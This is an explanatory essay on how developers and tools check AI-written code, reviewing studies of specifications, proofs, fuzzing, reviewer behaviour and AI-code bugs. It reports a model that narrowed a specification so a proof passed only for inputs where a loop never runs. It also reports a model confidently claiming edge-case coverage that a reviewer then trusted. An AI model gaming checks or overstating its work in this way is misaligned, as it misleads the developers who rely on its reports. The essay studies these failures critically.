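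Every proof passed, because the wrong order causes no run-time error and the specification didn't state the right one. The opening exchange also succeeded, since it doesn't use these keys. The mistake appeared when the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation written by other people, and the first encrypted message came out wrong. If the agent's program had connected only to another copy of itself, both copies would have computed the same wrong keys and exchanged messages without error.

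A specification that gave the order of the four fields would have caught the mistake, because the proof would have failed. But an agent that misreads the standard could put the same error in the specification, so Philipp asks a person to check the specification against the standard.

A second mistake that the proofs missed was in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. It passed the official test examples for that size, and only the examples for the larger sizes exposed the error. Neither proofs nor test examples would show whether a program's running time reveals its secret key, so Philipp also required the code to pass timing tests.

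### The sentence nobody wrote

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (*SWE-Proof*, 2026) measured how much a specification helps on ordinary software. They wrote formal specifications, which a proof checker can read, for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the tasks unaided, 88.2% when told which files and functions to change, and about 95% when given the correct specification. When it had to write its own specification first, it resolved between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the proof tool, about the same as with no specification.

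Only 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit. The most common fault was leaving out part of the required behavior. The proof then doesn't cover the missing part, just as Philipp's proofs didn't cover the order of the fields. The correct specifications came from a process that could see the maintainers' fix, so a developer who writes a specification in advance probably can't expect the full ten-point gain.

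Ma and colleagues also had a model look for inputs on which Opus 4.8's accepted changes behaved differently from the maintainers' versions. It found such inputs in 26.8% of the 500 tasks, or almost a third of the tasks where the change had passed the hidden tests. (The paper gives 26.8% as the share of passing changes, but it is the drop from 85.0% to 58.2% of all tasks.) Some of those differences may be harmless, since a task can allow more than one behavior.

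An agent can also make a proof easy by narrowing the specification. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model had to prove what a loop computes. In some attempts, it proved this only for starting values of zero or less, for which the loop never runs. These proofs were valid but useless, and a separate check rejected them because they did not cover certain required inputs.

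Even a good proof can't rule out bugs in code it doesn't cover. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an agent fuzzed a compression program that other agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a proof-checking language. It found no memory errors in the program's own code in 105 million runs. But a 156-byte file that listed a false, enormous data size made the program run out of memory, because nobody had proved anything about the part that reads archive files. The agent also found a memory error in the software that runs every Lean program.

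The proof checker can also have a bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean accept a tiny false proof of a theorem whose real computer-checked proof is 13 million lines long. Lean's developers have since fixed it. For most developers, such a bug is a remote risk compared with a missing sentence in the specification.

The averaging function shows what a developer would have to supply for each kind of check to settle the case of the empty list:

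| Check | What it would report about the original function | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | Nothing, unless the project has a rule about empty lists | The rule |
| Fuzz test | Nothing, since the function returns NaN without crashing | A condition to test, such as "the result is never NaN" |
| Comparison with PostgreSQL | A difference, because PostgreSQL returns null | The decision that the shop should behave like PostgreSQL |
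| Proof that no run-time error occurs | A possible division by zero | The choice between a precondition and a check, and the result the check gives |
| Proof against a full specification | Any result other than the specified one | The specification, including the empty list |

### Keeping what a failure taught

A developer who finds a missing sentence can add it to the agent's standing instructions so that the next project starts with it. Philipp's agents updated a shared instruction file after every project. Zhai and colleagues did something similar, with experts examining failed proofs and the gaps in successful ones.

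One of their programs split text into words at whitespace. Its specification recognized four whitespace characters, while Python recognizes 29, and the proof passed anyway. After correcting the specification, the experts added a procedure to their collection for any specification that copies a library's behavior. The agent must name the exact version, compare every possible value if the set is small enough, and recheck any earlier proofs that depend on the corrected part. This is much more precise than "handle edge cases" because it defines when it applies and what evidence would satisfy it.

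Zhai and colleagues didn't measure whether this entry helped later, but they tested an earlier set of procedures on 31 small programs. They compared it with the task rules alone and with the rules plus general advice of the same length. GPT-5.6 Luna produced 19 acceptable specifications with the procedures and 15 with either alternative. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced 16 with the procedures, 17 with the rules alone and 18 with the general advice. These differences could all be due to chance. DeepSeek also reached its spending limit in 23 of its 31 attempts with the procedures, compared with 14 in each of the other settings, so a long list of lessons can use up money that the agent needs for the task.

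## How well developers check AI-written code

Rule checkers and proofs can miss a case that their rules or specifications leave out. Someone, usually a developer, has to notice the omission by reading the code or trying it out. Foresight-SWE contains only defects that reviewers missed, so experiments and surveys with developers give a better idea of how often reading code catches defects.

### The Stanford experiment

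In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues watched 47 people solve five small programming tasks that are easy to solve insecurely. Most were university students, and about one in seven wrote code for a living. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to use an AI assistant and the other 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web, had up to two hours and knew the tasks were about security. The assistant ran codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022 that is far weaker than the models developers use now.

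The table gives the share of people in each group whose answer was secure or insecure. The remaining answers fell in between or didn't run well enough to judge.

| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
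| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

The group with the assistant wrote fewer secure answers on four of the five tasks. Across all five, about 19% of its answers were secure, compared with 31% in the other group. The exception was the C task, but none of the assistant group's secure answers to it met all the requirements. They left out the commas, printed the number instead of returning it, or didn't work.

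These differences are less solid than the paper's abstract suggests. When the researchers adjusted for security training and experience, and for testing five tasks at once, the assistant had no significant effect on any single task. Pooling the tasks gave a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The figures for the database task are also inconsistent. The share of the control group whose code was open to attack is 7% in the text, but the breakdown of answers adds up to 21%. If 21% is right, the difference from the assistant group's 36% could easily be due to chance.

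In the folder task, one participant tried to prevent a flaw but still submitted code that contained it. The function had to refuse any file outside a folder called `/safedir`. After getting a working function from the assistant, the participant asked again, adding that it must not open files outside that folder. The new version checked whether the path began with `/safedir`. But `/safedir/../secrets` also begins that way, and it leads outside the folder because the two dots mean "go up one folder". A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, can also lead outside. "What happens if the path contains two dots?" would have been a good named-case question, but only someone who knew the trick could ask it. Most participants who got this right already knew about the trick or found it on the web.

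On every task, people with the assistant also rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without, although only two of them were in the control group. One participant wrote tests for the signing function, saw them pass and still submitted an insecure answer, because the tests checked only whether signing worked.

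### Trusting less and prompting more

Early versions of the abstract also included the claim that participants who trusted the assistant less and worked more on their prompts produced code with fewer vulnerabilities. The published abstract omits this claim, but the paper still has some evidence for both parts of it.

On the folder task, people with secure answers rated their trust in the assistant 1.5 on average, while people with insecure answers rated it 4.0. On the signing task, the averages were 1.0 and 3.53. Only four people in the assistant group solved the folder task securely and only one solved the signing task securely, so the 1.0 is one person's rating.

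The clearest figures on prompting concern temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's output varies. On the encryption task, 20% of answers were insecure among people who changed it, compared with 70% among those who didn't. People who changed it also had a lower share of insecure answers on the folder, database and C tasks. Those who gave the assistant function headers to complete, or included small helper functions in their prompts, also got secure code more often.

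These findings don't show that distrust or careful prompting makes code safer, because the researchers assigned the assistant at random but couldn't assign trust or effort. Knowing how encryption goes wrong could lead someone to find fault with the assistant's answer, trust it less, reword the request and submit safer code. Consistent with this, participants with security experience copied the assistant's output 9% of the time on the encryption task, compared with 22% for the others. Participants also rated their trust after the work, so anyone who had noticed the assistant make a mistake had a reason to rate it lower.

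Only 1% of the prompts in the experiment mentioned security or safety, even though the researchers had said at the start that the subject was security. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of asking for secure code.

### What developers say they read

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, most of whom used AI assistants several times a day. 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Another 45% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away. All but one had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 78.5% had done so more than once or twice.

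Between 10% and 13% of developers with up to seven years of programming experience read every line of AI-written code, but the share jumped to about half among those with eight years or more. The most common check was running the code and looking at the output, which 73% did, while 27% used unit tests and 21% asked a colleague.

Developers who read AI-written code more carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. The correlation was −0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is strong for a survey. But developers rated both their own care and their own bugs, and those who like to think of themselves as careful might remember fewer mistakes. Other careful habits may also contribute, since the survey found that careful readers tended to plan their prompts.

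Some of the answers show how developers who know better still let bugs through. One respondent merged a change after a skim because the model had confidently summarized the edge cases it claimed to handle. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me," the respondent wrote. Asking an assistant whether it has covered the edge cases is likely to produce a similar summary, which is no evidence about the code until somebody tries one of the cases. Another developer, whom the researchers watched at work, accepted output he doubted because he had already paid for the tokens and didn't want to waste them.

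Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, a majority of them in the United States. Of the 202 who answered the question, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce, though this is their opinion and nobody timed the reviews. About half (51%) found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible, and 55% found it hard to review large changes or changes to several files. Still, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. That is about twice the share of developers in Bangladesh who read every line before running the code, which is a stricter standard.

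Developers who review code carefully may still miss what the agent did while writing it. Agents ask permission to run commands, read files or change the settings of live systems, and the effects of these actions may never appear in the finished code. Among the careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could be chance. People who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to do this than people who hadn't (70% compared with 43%). That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might have affected both how many incidents they heard about and how many actions they approved.

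Wu and colleagues started with 583 submissions and discarded nearly two thirds, mostly because people had filled in the questionnaire implausibly fast. That was probably right, but the results depend on the criteria they used to exclude submissions.

### Reviewers under observation

People who review AI-written code often say they take extra care with it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested this with an eye tracker. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organizations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. In two of the files, a label marked one or two passages as AI-generated and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. People had actually written all of the code, which the researchers took from projects as they stood before October 2021. Each passage carried the label for some reviewers and not for others, so any difference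 in behavior came from the label.

The reviewers spent longer looking at labeled code. For one six-line passage, the label added about 5 seconds to the usual 15, and for a 25-line passage it added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. It made no real difference on very short and simple passages. The researchers also measured how far the reviewers' eyes jumped between stops, since short jumps are a sign of close reading. The label didn't change that distance, although many reviewers said they had read the labeled code more thoroughly.

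This counts against the idea that developers approve AI-written code with little scrutiny. If anything, the label made them slower. It is unknown whether the extra time helped them find bugs, because the researchers planted faults in the files but didn't score whether anyone found them. It may have helped, since Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. Reviewers may also have spent some of the time comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 of them said they used. The study had them review four short files in front of an eye tracker, which is very different from approving a thousand-line change at the end of a working day.

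The reviewers also disagreed about what to look for. A test manager trusted AI more than people to get the logic right and expected style problems instead, while a software developer expected logical errors that would pass the tests.

Repository data covers more developers and shows how they work when nobody is observing them. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared the work of 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they started using agents. Testing improved slightly on all three measures, and pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. They changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, so the cause is more likely a trend across software development than the use of agents.

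That reading is fair, with two reservations. Developers in the comparison group may have used chat assistants that left no trace in the repository, so AI could still have contributed to the trend. An agent can also write tests and long descriptions by itself, so an increase in either doesn't necessarily mean that people checked more. Added tests would count as an improvement even if they contained the same mistake as the code.

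Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, found that a project's core developers reviewed agents' pull requests more intensively than its occasional contributors did, and that the occasional contributors were more likely to merge them without running the project's automatic checks. Overall, developers accepted 74.1% of the agents' contributions without any change. Many may have needed none, but probably not all were sound, since Barnett found that agents' merged pull requests more often required a later fix.

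### Mistakes that got through

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, November 2026) catalogs 87 kinds of problem that developers blame on AI-written code. It draws on 230 commits (saved changes to a project) in which a developer repaired something and named an AI tool as the cause, 453 exchanges with ChatGPT in which the developer or the model acknowledged a mistake in the code, and interviews with 20 people who use AI coding tools.

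The first two sources catch mistakes at different moments. By the time a developer writes a commit to repair AI-written code, the mistake is already in the project. In a conversation, the developer usually catches it earlier. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of which mistakes get through:

| Kind of mistake | Repaired in a later commit | Caught in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approach to the whole problem | 7 | 54 |
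| Use of a function or attribute that doesn't exist | 15 | 47 |
| Feature missing or half built | 8 | 27 |
| Missing edge case | 13 | 25 |
| Inadequate error handling or defensive checks | 12 | 1 |

Developers usually notice a wrong approach as soon as they run the code, so few such mistakes reach the project. Missing edge cases made up about 6% of the cases in both sources, which means that developers were not especially good at catching them early. Weak error handling turned up almost entirely in the commits, which makes sense because nobody sees it until something fails. The counts are small and the two sources cover different people and tools, so the table supports a general tendency at most.

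In the conversations, developers typically found the edge case by running into it. They asked for some code, tried it and reported an error, and the model then replied that it hadn't handled the case. One developer pasted in the message "firstBatch.items is not iterable", and ChatGPT replied with an apology and added a check that the list exists. The developer hadn't thought of the case in advance. An error message works at least as well as a question that names the case, but the averaging function wouldn't produce one.

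Some mistakes that reached a project did not involve unusual input. In one project, Copilot sorted a poll's options alphabetically, which nobody had asked for. In another, it called `selectRelevantChunks()` where the task needed `selectChunks()`, and the developer first thought the cause was a wrong data type. The developer blamed Copilot "(and my poor review skills)" in the commit that fixed the bug. Both mistakes look reasonable, and a reviewer has to know what the program is for to spot them. Nineteen of the 20 interviewees mentioned subtle bugs that are difficult to find by inspection.

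Tufano and colleagues also recorded what caused each mistake when the cause was clear. They traced 116 mistakes to the model, for example because it had lost track of a long conversation or invented a function. They traced another 70 to the request, which in 43 cases left out part of the requirements. Asking the model to look again could plausibly help with many of the 116, but it wouldn't supply requirements the developer had left out.

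The catalog contains only mistakes that a developer noticed, and the commits include only those that the developer also attributed to an AI tool in writing. The catalog unavoidably omits bugs that nobody has noticed.

### Losing track of one's own code

Developers can ask better questions about code they understand, and writing code is one way to understand it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent writes the code. They had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the program themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

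After working for up to 50 minutes, the students answered twelve unannounced questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. The agent users had finished the game faster and more accurately, but their average score on the questions was lower by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a large effect.

The gap appeared in three of the four kinds of question. The fourth kind, which is the closest to asking about an edge case, showed students a piece of their code and asked what the website would do if that code changed in a certain way. Agent users did not do reliably worse on these questions. They knew less about what their program contained, but apparently they could still reason about it when shown the relevant lines. In a large program, finding those lines is often the difficult part.

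In a second task, every student had to extend their game using only the chatbot, for instance by adding a reset button. The agent users started with better code but did no better overall. A statistical analysis suggests that their weaker understanding canceled out the benefit of their better starting code.

Students who asked the agent for explanations did not show better understanding. The six who did so answered 63.5% of the questions correctly on average, the lowest figure for any way of prompting, although they scored slightly better than the others on a background quiz. Students who copied the task requirements into the prompt scored 65.4%, and those who told the agent which code elements to use scored 74.3%. (Balepur and colleagues write that the copiers did worst, but their figures put the explanation group lower.) Six students are too few to show that explanations are useless, and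 students who were already lost had the most reason to ask for them.

The way students reviewed the agent's edits also seemed to matter. Those who accepted changes one file at a time scored 77.7%, while those who accepted everything at once by sending their next prompt scored 61.5%. But the first group already knew more about web programming, and they still scored below the average of the students who had used the chatbot. Students whose programs were shorter and had fewer comments understood them better. A standing instruction to guard against every possible input makes code longer, so it may make the code harder for the developer to check.

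Unlike the Stanford participants, these students judged their own understanding fairly accurately. Their ratings tended to match their scores, and the agent users reported weaker understanding than the chatbot users. The students still preferred the agent, and one wondered what the point was of learning all this when the AI could build it.

The experiment covers students, one small game and a model from 2025, and professionals in a familiar project may lose less. Latif and colleagues found a hint of this when they watched 14 developers build an application and interrupted each one midway with a request to explain, fix or change part of it. How quickly people responded depended on what they had written or deliberately read, not on seniority. Two developers who had typed almost nothing were as quick as those who had written everything by hand. Their teams' instruction files had made the agent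 arrange the code in a way they already knew. Such instructions don't directly make the code more robust, but they help a person find the line to ask about.

### When the developer cannot read the code

In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) describe a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, with scheduling, payroll and support for taking notes. She could not have written the code herself or checked it by reading it. Ferris and Bonilla cite the experiment by Balepur and colleagues as one reason to look for other forms of control, and her project includes some examples.

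She approved a plan before the agent wrote anything. A second agent, which hadn't seen the first agent's conversation, reviewed each change, and she then tried the result in a private copy of the system. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question and compared their answers. Nothing reached the live system without her approval, and the agents had no access to patients' real data.

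This worked well for anything she could see. An operator like her could find the fault in the averaging function by opening a new product's page and seeing "NaN stars". She would have to think to try a product without ratings, but she wouldn't need to know JavaScript. The rule that fails to hide the product is harder to catch, because nothing on the page shows that the product should be missing.

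Backups, audits and automatic monitoring can't be checked by looking at a page, and most of the failures that Ferris and Bonilla describe occurred there:

- Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, without establishing that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running and raised no alarm.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had produced a result, so checks that never ran disappeared from the total.
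- A monitor mistook a long but legitimate job for a failure and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

An operator who asks the agent "are the backups working?" in this situation may well be told yes, because every monitor reports success. "What happens if a backup fails?" is a better question, but the reply describes code she can't read. She needs to ask for something she can observe, such as a restore of last night's backup into the private copy, where she can look for an appointment she made yesterday. She took the same approach to tests. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers, and she had the agents recreate a known failure to confirm that the test caught it.

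The operator lacked a specialist's knowledge of what tends to go wrong, but public lists can provide some of it. Ferris and Bonilla compared the project's checks with three standard lists of software weaknesses and the relevant parts of US health-privacy law, none of which she had consulted when the checks were made. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, a respectable result for someone in her position, although the models had probably encountered the public lists in training. A check can also cover an item without working, as the backup monitors showed, and this was a single project whose operator helped to design the process under study. An operator can give an agent such a list and ask it to demonstrate what the system does for each item. The list then supplies named-case questions that she didn't have to think of herself.
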